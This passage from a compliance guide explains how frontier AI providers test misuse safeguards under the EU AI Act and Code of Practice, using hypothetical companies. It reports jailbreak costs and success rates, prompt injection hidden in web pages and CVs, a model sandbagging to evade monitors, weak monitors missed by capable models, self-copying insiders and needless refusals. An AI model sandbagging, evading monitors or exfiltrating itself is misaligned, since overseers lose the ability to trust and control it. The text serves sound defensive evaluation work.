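| Meta, February 2025 | Chemical and biological | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical | Yes | Through AI self-improvement | No |
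| Anthropic, May 2025 | Yes | Under study, no formal threshold | Through automated AI research | No |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI tracked persuasion in an earlier version of its framework but removed it in 2025, leaving it to other policies. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own framework a few months later. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the compliance framework Anthropic prepared for it covers cyber offence and loss of control as well as CBRN weapons. Its scope is therefore closer to the law's definition of catastrophic risk than the scope of the company's 2025 policy.

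A company can name a risk in its framework without testing for it well. In July 2025, CSET cited a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

Companies that sign the Code need a Framework that covers all four compulsory risks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, offers a template based mainly on the Code, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). A signatory must give the AI Office its full Framework but may publish a shorter version, so a gap in the public document does not prove a breach. Meta has not signed the Code. If it relied on its 2025 list of risks for a systemic-risk model, it would have to explain to the Commission why it had left out loss of control and manipulation.

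## Testing resistance to misuse, errors and faults

Alder's scenarios describe how its model could contribute to large-scale harm. Alder must now test whether the model can give the help those scenarios describe, and whether its safeguards would stop a determined person from getting it. Birch's hiring tool needs different tests, because it must keep working when a CV is garbled, a component fails or an applicant tries to trick it.

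### What the laws ask for

Article 55(1)(a) makes adversarial testing compulsory for systemic-risk models but sets no result that a model must achieve. The European Commission's text of the Code goes a little further, requiring in Measure 5.1 that safeguards be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", given how the provider releases the model. The measure mentions jailbreaking, which means getting a model to give help that its provider forbids, and fine-tuning attacks, which train the model to stop refusing.

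The Code does not define "sufficiently". In practice, its meaning depends on the harm, because a provider may release a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, a safeguard that stops a model from helping with nerve agents has to hold for much longer than one that stops it from helping with spam.

Article 15, in the European Commission's online version, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those caused by interaction with people or other systems. Providers of systems that keep learning after sale must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The attacks listed in Article 15 include tampered data, tampered pre-trained components, misleading inputs and attacks on confidentiality. Providers must state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions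 for use.

Resistance to accidental errors and resistance to attacks need separate scores, because a chatbot that handles spelling mistakes perfectly may still write a fraudulent email for someone who words the request cleverly. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) counts steady performance under ordinary variation as robustness and resistance to attack as safety.

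### Setting up a misuse test

Alder first decides whose attack to imitate. Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities (elicitation) as the misusers in the scenario. In the ransomware scenario, the misusers are a criminal group of about ten people who have months to work. Four testers working for 20 days put in 80 working days, compared with about 600 for ten criminals working for three months. Alder can narrow the gap by giving its testers advantages that criminals lack, such as a copy of the rules its filters apply and accounts that it will not ban.

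Alder then needs to test at least two versions of the model: the one with the fewest safeguards, to learn what the model can do, and the one meant for release, to learn what an attacker could get from it. Suppose the first answers 80 of 100 hard questions about attacking networks and the second answers two. The safeguards look excellent until a tester finds a jailbreak that gets the release version to answer 75. If Alder had tested only the release version with plain questions, it would have concluded that the model was weak, when the model is in fact capable and its safeguards can be broken.

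The test must also give the model the tools it will have in use, because the software around a model, which lets it run code or split a task into steps, can greatly change the result. For example, the best such software in late 2024 raised the average success rate on a set of programming tasks by almost 40%, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2025.

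A model may also deliberately do badly when it recognises a test, which is called sandbagging. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for signs of unprompted sandbagging and found none. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, reports that the model could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors. Alder therefore cannot rely only on reading the model's reasoning. It can also fine-tune a copy of the model on similar tasks and check whether the score jumps.

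Under Appendix 3.3, Alder must consider whether its safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has bypassed them, and how likely they are to weaken in future. The more its release decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard. If Alder plans to publish the model's parameters, its testers must try fine-tuning attacks on a copy without the filters that run on Alder's own computers.

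The testers need expertise in both the technology and the risk. A skilled jailbreaker who knows no biology cannot tell a dangerous answer from one that is plausible but wrong. As signs of expertise, Appendix 3.4 mentions a relevant PhD, the design of a widely used test, or three years of relevant work. It gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for testing with most risks and methods. A provider may allow less, but would need a good reason to allow only three days.

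For each failure, Alder should record the model version, the safeguards that were running, the number of tries, the full exchange and how much the answer would help a real attacker. The Model Report must contain all results relevant to understanding the risk, an explanation of the elicitation, and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection matters because a company choosing its own examples would tend to pick ones in which the model clearly refused.

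Alder has to test the model again after a fix. If it only trains the model to refuse the exact prompts that worked, those prompts will stop working, but the weakness may remain. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, it repeated known jailbreaks, tried systematic variations of them, and searched for new ones. Alder could do the same, and it should also check whether the fix has made the model refuse harmless questions.

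### Four ways of testing

| Method | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of prompts | Comparing versions cheaply | A provider can train for it, and attacks become dated |
| Expert testers | Finding new and subtle weaknesses | Slow, and results depend on the people |
| Automated attackers | Making very many tries and adapting to answers | May miss what a person would think of |
| Uplift study with novices | Measuring real help to a misuser | Expensive, and hard to run safely to the end |

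A model looks most robust when it is tested on a fixed set of attacks that its developer already knows. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested the two models with four families of automated attack, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The models stopped nearly all of the fixed attacks, and most of the remaining failures came from attacks that adapted to the model's answers.

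That study also shows how much the results depend on marking. A panel of three AI models rechecked every apparent success and decided by majority vote. This removes false alarms, but it cannot recover harmful answers that the first round marked as harmless. A company that marks answers automatically should also have people read a sample of the supposed refusals.

Uplift studies measure how much a model helps people carry out a task. Jailbreak tests cannot measure this, because a model may break its provider's rules and still give an answer that is useless to a beginner. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times higher for those using leading AI models than for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

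Odds are easy to misread as probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives 1.175, which corresponds to a success rate of 54%. Across the confidence interval, the rate would run from 41% to 66%. The study measured written plans, so a beginner with a successful plan might still fail in the laboratory. Alder could use a study like this to measure how much the AI model raises a misuser's chance of completing one step, a figure its risk model lacks.

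### How many tries are enough

Suppose Alder's testers try 300 times to get forbidden help with a biological weapon and fail every time. The true failure rate of the safeguards, *p*, could still be well above zero. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which 300 clean tries would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01, or 1%

A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of clean tries. An attacker can also keep trying. If each try has a 0.1% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 is:

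1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 0.63, or 63%

The two calculations together show how much testing a claim of safety needs.

| Tries without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Attacker's chance in 1,000 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

A pass mark such as "99% of attacks refused" therefore means little unless we know how many tries an attacker gets. It might be adequate if Alder bans an account after two suspicious requests, but it would be useless for a model that people can download and attack as often as they like.

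A single failure also increases the amount of testing needed. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, Alder needs about 3,000 tries with no failures, or about 4,700 with one. It should fix the number in advance, because a team that keeps testing until the figures look good will report a lower failure rate than the true one. AISI has published a free tool that continues an evaluation where results are uncertain and stops it where they are precise enough. A stopping rule like this is sound if the company chooses it before seeing the results.

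The formulas assume, not quite accurately, that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the attacker learns nothing from one attempt that would help with the next. The system card for GPT-6 Astra reports a test by the company Gray Swan of 1,810 attacks hidden in material that an AI agent reads while working, such as a web page. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the attacks succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases on average.

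If every scenario were equally vulnerable, each attempt would have about a 0.6% chance of success, and at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 45% of the time. But if attacks always succeeded in 8.5% of the scenarios and never in the others, the success rate after 100 attempts would still be 8.5%. The true figure could lie anywhere between the two, so Alder should publish results for each scenario as well as the average. A real attacker who learns from each refusal could do better than either estimate.

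Alder can combine safeguards, but it should test the combined system rather than just multiply the separate failure rates. If the model wrongly answers 2% of attacks and a separate filter misses 5% of harmful answers, the combined failure rate is 0.1% only if the two fail independently. They may instead fail on the same attacks. AISI warns that a capable model may understand a form of communication that a weaker monitoring model does not, and a request in that form could get past both safeguards.

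A usable pass mark must specify the attacker, the number of attempts, what counts as a failure and the confidence level. For biological weapons, Alder might require that an automated attacker succeed in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts, at 95% confidence, and that four experts with 20 days find no reusable jailbreak. If the experts found one on day 19, the model would fail regardless of the automated attacker's success rate.

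### How long safeguards hold

Some testers measure the time or money needed to break a model, which is more informative about real attackers than a refusal rate. AISI used requests for help with biological misuse to compare two leading systems released six months apart. Its expert broke the earlier system in ten minutes with a publicly known jailbreak. Breaking the later one took a new jailbreak and more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort, so a two-hour test would have missed its weakness.

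Both jailbreaks were universal, meaning they worked on a wide range of forbidden requests. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by then. They drew out answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Seven hours is a large improvement on ten minutes, but it is still less than one working day for an expert. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

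Two systems cannot establish a trend for the industry, and biological misuse is among the areas that companies defend best. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) put the effort needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Models with published parameters were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Alder therefore needs a separate result for each kind of risk, since a strong score in biology is little evidence of resistance to misuse for cyberattacks. Digital Watch reported in *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* that AISI's experts later found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied.

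More capable models are not necessarily more resistant to attack. In AISI's data, models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The work a company put into its defences seemed to matter much more.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research non-profit FAR.AI, compares how much it costs to jailbreak four models. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against the models under identical conditions, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as cyberattacks. Finding a universal jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 cost $58 across all the areas tested, and $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way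 would cost more than $14,000.

In Alder's risk model, the amateur attacker in the cyberattack scenarios had a budget of $1,000, which would be enough to break two of the four models by this method. But these prices are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's software and little skill. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

Claude Fable 5 passed this test but still had failures in the study of 7,826 requests. The results are compatible because FAR.AI looked for one method that works on most requests, while the other study counted each harmful request that any attack could get answered. FAR.AI's result matters more for a bioweapon, where the attacker needs help with many steps, and the other study's result matters more when a single answer is enough to cause harm.

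### What one system card shows

In a large testing programme for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI first used fixed prompts on biology, violence and cyberattacks, written by programs trained to find jailbreaks. Half of the prompts came from a program that OpenAI had kept out of the model's training, a sensible check on whether the model had merely learned to recognise familiar attacks.

The comparison with older models is less informative because the attackers wrote the prompts to break those models, which were therefore bound to score badly. The same problem may affect the figures in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which reports that the new model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attack in twelve still got past the new model's own refusals, and OpenAI relies on further filters and monitoring to catch those.

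A second set of tests used attackers that could respond to the model's answers over several turns. Here OpenAI counted the model as successful only if it resisted all *n* attempts. This is a much better measure for misuse than an average, because an attacker needs only one success.

Independent testing found a smaller improvement than OpenAI's own testing did. In OpenAI's internal test of instructions hidden in outside material, the failure rate fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21%, an 18-fold reduction. In Gray Swan's test, the rate over 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, or by about two-thirds. The tests differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that OpenAI trained and tested the model with the same family of attacking programs. A reviewer should give more weight to results from attackers that the developer did not train against.

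OpenAI also used about 200,000 hours of standard AI chip time on one part of its automated search for jailbreaks, counting only the time used to run the model under attack. The searches found new ways to get help with developing exploits, and the company added protections. Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own testers could read the model's hidden reasoning and the internal safeguard rules, while the outside firms saw which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, so the firms' failure to find such a jailbreak is weaker evidence of robustness than it first appears.

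### The cost of refusing too much

A model that refused every request would pass every misuse test but be useless. Needless refusals also harm people, such as a doctor asking about a toxin or a security team trying to confirm a flaw before criminals use it.

Suppose Alder's chatbot gets 10 million biology questions a day, of which 1,000 come from people with harmful aims. A filter that stops 99% of the harmful questions and wrongly blocks 2% of the others would stop 990 harmful questions and block about 200,000 harmless ones. If Alder tightens the filter to stop 99.9% and the wrongful blocks rise to 5%, it would stop nine more harmful questions but also block about 300,000 more harmless ones. That could be worthwhile when the harmful questions seek help with a pandemic virus, but not when they are about household chemicals.

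GPT-6 Astra illustrates the trade-off between blocking harmful requests and answering harmless ones. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the share of safe responses to the most severe requests rose from 94.3% to 99.8%, while needless refusals rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. SecureBio, an outside group, ran another test with the safeguards switched on, in which refusals rose from 66.2% to 82.9% for harmful requests and from 1% to 4.7% for harmless ones.

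The model gave safe responses 99.8% of the time in one test and refused 82.9% of questions in the other, even though the second test included extra safeguards. The two groups used different questions and defined success differently. A company could badly mislead a regulator by quoting either figure without the questions used to produce it.

Giving vetted users more access can reduce the trade-off. Defenders use working demonstrations of security flaws to decide what to repair first. By default, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved building one, but it completed 92% with the access OpenAI gives approved defenders. The safeguard then depends partly on how well the company checks applicants, so Alder would also have to test that process, for instance by having someone apply with a false identity.

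### China's pass marks

China regulates refusals in both directions. TC260-003, the document behind the current national standard, requires a provider to keep three banks of test questions and draw random samples from them:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions covering all 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
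| Questions the service should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

A company should check these figures against the text of the national standard before relying on them. The third bank includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a service cannot pass by avoiding every sensitive subject.

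The pass marks are lenient for a misuse test. A service may answer 15 of the 300 questions it should have refused and still pass. Allowing for chance, the true rate of wrongful answers for a service that answers 15 could be between about 3% and 8%. At 5%, someone who asked 20 such questions would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. That risk may be tolerable when the answer is a rude remark about a minority, but not when it is help with a weapon.

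Fixed marks, like China's data samples, give results that outsiders can check and compare, and a company knows in advance what it has to achieve. But companies learn the test. A provider that writes its own question bank can train on it, and a bank written in 2024 will not contain attacks invented in 2026.

The EU's "state of the art" duty becomes stricter as attackers and defences improve, without any change to the law. But Alder cannot know beforehand whether its testing will satisfy the AI Office, and the Office has to argue each case.

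Combining a minimum standard with open-ended testing would probably work better than using either alone. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards lists attacks that a leading model should withstand, based only on defences that other developers already use. FAR.AI does not treat a pass as proof of security, but a failure means the developer has not done what its competitors do. The AI Office could adopt a similar minimum, update it often, and still require open-ended testing beyond it.

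Such a minimum would also make enforcement easier. By signing the Code's Safety and Security chapter, xAI promised sufficiently robust safeguards. A $58 jailbreak gives the AI Office a specific question to put to the company, though it does not by itself prove that xAI broke its promise, because the company may have other protections or may have since fixed the weakness.

Some weaknesses should count as failures regardless of a system's other scores. For example, the framework by Raza and colleagues gives a system the lowest safety score if it takes unsafe actions in at least 20% of tests. Alder would need a far lower limit for severe misuse.

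### Testing Birch's tool for errors and faults

Birch can rely less on paperwork here than in data governance, because five of the seven checks that Buscemi and colleagues derive from Article 15 are tests. They cover extreme loads, changes in the data, deliberately caused faults, attacks, and whether the system's confidence matches its accuracy. The other two are controls, one for backup components and one for handing over to a person.

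Changes in the data can cause errors even when nothing breaks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a hospital that buys a new X-ray machine. The patients are the same, but the images look slightly different from those the model was trained on, so its accuracy may fall. For Birch, the equivalent might be a job website changing its CV layout. Birch can convert 500 old CVs to several new layouts and run them through the tool again. The applicants' qualifications are the same, so if 60 of the 500 move on or off the shortlist, the tool is reacting to the layout.

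To test for faults, Birch can cut the connection to Alder's model in a test copy of the tool, delete half the text of some CVs, or send ten times the normal number of CVs at once. An unnoticed error would be worse than a crash, which somebody will notice. For example, the tool might give a score of zero to everyone whose file failed to load, and employers might then reject them. The tool should instead mark those applications as unscored and pass them to a recruiter.

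Tests also need to check whether the tool's confidence matches its accuracy. If it gives each of 100 applicants a 90% chance of being suitable, about 90 of them should be suitable. If only 70 are, recruiters will trust the tool too much.

Applicants may also try to manipulate the tool by adding text to their CVs that is meant for it rather than the recruiter, in the hope of a higher rank. Birch can add such text to CVs with known scores and measure how much the scores change. It should test the whole product, because Alder's safeguards are designed to prevent dangerous answers and may not prevent a high score for a weak candidate.

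A feedback loop takes longer to appear. *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a compliance guide, describes a hiring tool whose existing bias grows stronger when the tool is retrained on its own outputs. Birch can simulate several years of this with old records by retraining one copy of the tool only on the applicants that copy would have shortlisted, and another on a random selection of applicants. If the first copy's scores for women fall further behind the second's in each round, there is a feedback loop. Employers could weaken it by interviewing a few applicants chosen at random.

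Article 15 imposes this duty only on systems that continue to learn after sale. If Birch freezes the tool and sells a retrained version every year, the duty may not apply, but Birch would still have to look for the same effect under Article 10.

Birch cannot inspect Alder's model for tampering, so it depends on Alder's assurances and its own tests. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) tells companies to rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use. Birch should do this after fine-tuning the model and whenever Alder updates it. A change Alder makes to stop a jailbreak could alter how the tool ranks applicants, and Alder would have no reason to check for this.

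## Deciding whether to release, and reporting the reasons

Once Alder has its risk estimates and test results, it has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model. Commitment 4 of the Code requires Alder to set its own risk limits, justify them and proceed only if the model stays within them. Neither the AI Act nor the Code gives a figure for acceptable risk.

### Risk tiers

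Under Measure 4.1, Alder divides each systemic risk into tiers, which are measurable levels of capability or risk. It must define the tiers by what the model can do, though it may also use the model's tendencies or estimates of harm. For each tier, its Framework describes the safeguards and security Alder would need. Alder may still release a model that reaches a tier, but only once those protections are in place.

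In METR's template Framework, the example tier for cyberattacks begins when a model, tested at its full ability, can solve with 50% reliability hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. For biological and chemical weapons, the template compares a model with three models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4, whose developers had decided as a precaution that the models might have reached a similar threshold. METR presumes that any model with similar scores on biology tests has reached the threshold.

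METR left the tier for manipulation blank for companies to fill in. Alder cannot leave it blank, because manipulation is one of the four compulsory risks for which the Code requires measurable tiers. Alder may use different criteria for any other systemic risk if tiers are unsuitable.

At least one tier must lie above the model's current level. Suppose Alder's only cyber tier began at a score of 20% and its model scored 38%. Later versions could then become far more dangerous without triggering any new safeguard. With a higher tier, Alder has to plan for a stronger model before it has one ready to sell. It must also estimate when its models will reach that tier, so it can start early on protections that take months to build.

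A tier describes how capable a model is, not how much harm a company would accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that established risk standards start from an explicit level of tolerable risk, while AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds. The Code requires Alder to justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable. In the ransomware scenario, Alder's model would add about $51 million of harm a year. If Alder considers $5 million acceptable, its safeguards must prevent about 90% of the added harm. The estimate is very uncertain, but writing down the limit at least allows a reviewer to dispute it.

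Alder must also judge the overall risk. If each of the four compulsory risks has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and they are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.99^4 ≈ 0.039, or 3.9%

A company that accepts up to 2% for each risk but only 3% overall would have to reduce at least one of them.

### How a safety margin can decide the result

Alder adapts METR's cyber tier into a set of 100 challenges and decides that a model reaches the tier if it solves 50 of them. Its model solves 38. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin for errors in the assessment, later improvements in the model and possible safeguard failures, so scoring below 50 is not enough by itself.

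Suppose that testers later got scores 3, 5, 6 and 8 percentage points higher on Alder's four previous models than Alder had measured before release. Alder takes the largest error and adds 8 points for weak elicitation. Its models have also tended to gain about one point a month from better tools, and the next review is six months away, so it adds another 6:

38 + 8 + 6 = 52

The adjusted score is above 50%, so Alder treats the tier as reached and needs the stronger safeguards. It should also define a higher tier, since this one no longer gives it any warning.

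If Alder had used the average of its past errors, 5.5 points, the result would have been different:

38 + 5.5 + 6 = 49.5

The same model with the same test score would now fall below the tier. Alder chooses the margin and saves money if it is small. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate for the systemic risk". An allowance of 5.5 points would have been too small for two of the four earlier models, so the larger figure is easier to defend when the possible harm is severe.

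Neither calculation allows for chance. With 100 challenges, the 95% confidence interval around 38% runs from about 28% to 48%, so chance alone could cause an error larger than either of Alder's allowances. Adding the worst case for every source of error would be very cautious, because the worst cases are unlikely to occur together. But Alder should at least report the interval, and could halve its width by using 400 challenges.

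A reviewer should check whether Alder chose its method before it saw the score. Comparing companies is harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that developers' frameworks differ in how they define tiers and in the buffers they leave between test results and thresholds. The same 38% score could therefore lead to strict safeguards at one company and none at another.

### If the risk is not acceptable

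Under Measure 4.2, Alder must find the risks acceptable before it proceeds with developing the model, using it internally or releasing it. If the risks are unacceptable, or Alder can foresee that they soon will be, it must act before going further. It can hold the model back, limit who may use it or, if the model is already on the market, withdraw it. Alder must also add safeguards or security measures and then repeat the assessment from the start.

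For example, Alder could offer its chatbot to the public with the hacking abilities blocked, and give the full version only to security firms it has checked.

A company that publishes its model's parameters cannot recall the copies that people download, so it needs a wider safety margin at the time of release.

### Safeguards and protection against theft

Under METR's template, a company needs security strong enough to stop most attackers from stealing the parameters before it develops a model that reaches the cyber tier. METR sets this requirement at the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Before release, the company also needs refusal training, filters, monitoring for criminal use, and identity checks for customers who want advanced hacking help.

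Protection against theft has to come first because the parameters are worth stealing as soon as they exist.

The conditions for biological and chemical weapons are stricter. They also require the company to filter its training data, keep the parameters private and verify that thousands of hours of adversarial testing find no universal jailbreak. The last requirement would be hard to meet, given that AISI's expert broke a leading system in less than a working day. METR warns that even these measures may not be enough.

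The Code lets the provider decide which safeguards go with each tier, but it is more specific about security. Alder must state which attackers it intends to stop, and these must include outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack, as well as insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves out. Among other measures, Alder encrypts the model's parameters, keeps a register of every device that stores them and limits the number of people with access to them. It may phase these measures in as the model becomes more capable.

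These security duties do not apply to a model less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Suppose Alder next makes a smaller, cheaper version of its model. Repeating every test might reveal little, so Appendix 2 of the Code provides a lighter route for a model that is no more dangerous than one already assessed. The comparison is made risk by risk, and Alder must show that:

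- the new model creates no materially different risk scenario
- it scores no higher than the older model on short tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible or harmless differences
- Alder knows of no other change that would materially increase the risk

If the small model scores 31% on the cyber challenges, compared with 38% for the original, it may qualify for cyber offence. But it would not qualify if Alder also weakened its refusals or gave it new tools that made attacks easier.

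A model that qualifies for one risk does not need outside evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, Alder can also skip the six-monthly report. Alder still has to send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the comparison. If the older model later turns out to be unsafe, Alder has six months to find another suitable model for comparison or complete the work it skipped.

The weakest part of this route is the choice of the older model. That model must normally have passed a full assessment under the Code, but models released before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025 do not need one. For those models, the provider needs only to know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A provider could therefore justify a new model by comparing it with an old one that nobody had fully assessed. A reviewer should ask for the older model's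 test results as well as the new one's.

### When rivals have released similar risks

Some frameworks contain marginal-risk clauses, which let a company relax its safeguards when competitors have released similarly dangerous models. The case for them is that holding back Alder's model prevents little harm if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, and that Alder would lose customers to less careful companies.

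For risks that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favours limits on how much AI increases harm, rather than on total harm. But it recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It also warns that if companies include their competitors' expected models in the baseline, each may act recklessly because it assumes the others will.

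The choice of baseline matters most. Suppose ransomware causes $102 million of harm a year, and every company accepts a model that adds up to 10% to the current level. After ten such releases, the annual harm would be:

$102 million × 1.1^10 ≈ $265 million

Each company could truthfully report a small increase, even though the total had more than doubled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this gradual rise a "boiling frog" problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects particularly to developers of open models who justify each release by comparing it with their previous one.

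On 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed these clauses with the Signatory Taskforce, a group of the Code's signatories that the Office chairs. The Office wanted companies to use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), a summary by the digital policy project CADE, and CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

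The German trade outlet Digital Magazin (2026) reports that the Office published its own account of the meeting on 3 August. According to the outlet, a provider must document which competing model it is using for comparison and which checks it will still carry out, but the Office has not settled on a method for judging such claims. CADE's summaries do not mention these details, so a company should confirm them with the Office before relying on them.

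The Office's position seems to leave the clauses lawful but hard to use. Alder would still have to show under Measure 4.1 that the risk from its own model is acceptable, and it cannot do that by pointing to a rival's carelessness. If Alder keeps such a clause, it should measure the added harm against a baseline from a fixed date, so that each release does not raise the baseline for the next.

### Who decides and who checks

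Commitment 8 is meant to prevent the people who want to release a model from being the only ones who judge its risks. It requires Alder to assign four responsibilities and describe the arrangement in its Framework. The Code presumes that a company has done this properly if it follows a structure like this one:

| Responsibility | Who could hold it at Alder | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Head of research or head of product | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents |
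| Support and monitoring | Chief risk officer | Carry out risk assessments and monitor how the owners manage the risks |
| Assurance | Head of internal audit | Tell the board whether the process is adequate |
| Oversight | Risk committee of the board | Supervise the whole process |

The chief risk officer must not also run research or product development. Alder must give everyone in the table enough staff, money, information and computing power for the job. It must also promote a healthy risk culture, for example by letting staff challenge decisions and by not punishing people who report dangers to the authorities.

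Companies have found the first part of this commitment hard to interpret. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which the EU's Publications Office released in October, focuses on the four responsibilities because they most need clarification. It compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a detailed checklist.

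The Code does not give the chief risk officer a veto, so Alder could follow the structure exactly and still let its chief executive overrule every objection. But Alder's Model Report must describe how the company decided to proceed. A reviewer should ask for the minutes of a decision where the risk officer and the product team disagreed, and check what happened next.

Before the Code's rules were enforceable, few companies described such a structure in public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Only Anthropic's described a role like a chief risk officer's in detail, and seven scored zero for internal audit.

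### Deadlines for the Framework

Alder must complete and approve its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that its model will pass 10^25 FLOP, and at least two weeks before release. Since Alder has to notify before the main training run, the four-week deadline will probably come first. After approving the Framework, Alder has five business days to give the AI Office the full text.

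Alder must review the Framework at least once a year after release, and sooner if something seriously undermines it, such as an incident with a similar model. The review covers whether the Framework is still adequate and whether Alder has followed it. Every update must include a log of what Alder changed and why. If Alder raises the start of its cyber tier from 50% to 60%, the AI Office will see the change and Alder's reason for it.

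### What goes into the Model Report

The copy of the Code published by the Future of Life Institute lists the contents of the Model Report in Measures 7.1 to 7.5:

- what the model is, how Alder trained it, how people are expected to use it and what instructions it follows
- why Alder considers the risks acceptable, including the safety margins
- the risks found, the estimates of harm and all relevant test results
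- the safeguards and security measures, with the limitations of the safeguards
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or the reason there were none
- plans for developing the model over the next six months, and any discoveries that could change the risks of AI more widely

The reasons for release matter most, and an extract from Alder's report could look like this:

| Item | Alder's entry for cyber offence |
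|---|---|
| Test result | 38 of 100 challenges solved; 95% interval 28% to 48% |
| Safety margin | 8 points for elicitation, 6 for expected gains |
| Tier | Treated as reached, at 52% |
| Reason for release | Advanced hacking help limited to checked customers; testers found no way around the limit in 20 working days |
| When this would no longer hold | Someone finds a reusable jailbreak; Alder adds new tools; the raw score passes 50% |
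| Decision | Head of product proposed release; risk officer agreed after a second test; board committee reviewed the decision |

The entry on when the reasons would no longer hold is especially useful because it commits Alder in advance. If a researcher publishes a reusable jailbreak in March, Alder cannot easily argue that it makes no difference.

Five random samples from each relevant evaluation, the minimum Alder must include, are enough to show what a test looked like but not to check its marking. If Alder marked 10% of the answers wrongly, the chance that none of the five would reveal it is:

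0.9^5 ≈ 0.59, or 59%

With 29 samples, the chance falls below 5%. The AI Office can request more samples, and should for any test that the release decision depends on.

Alder must deliver the report by the time it releases the model. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, Alder can send a short version first and the rest up to 15 business days later. The short version must give the reasons for release but can leave out the full test results, so the public could be using the model for three weeks before the Office sees them.

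Alder must update the report when something seriously undermines its reasons for release. If the cause is a change Alder makes to the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For each of its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or Alder will release a more capable one within a month.

The public may see only a summary of the results and safeguards, without details that would help attackers or reveal sensitive commercial information.

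### Publication under SB 53

If Alder trains a successor large enough to fall under California's SB 53, it will also have to publish a framework for catastrophic risk, and a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model.

| | The Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Full text to the AI Office; summary published where necessary | Published, with limited redactions |
| Limits on risk | Measurable tiers, with a justification | The company describes its own thresholds |
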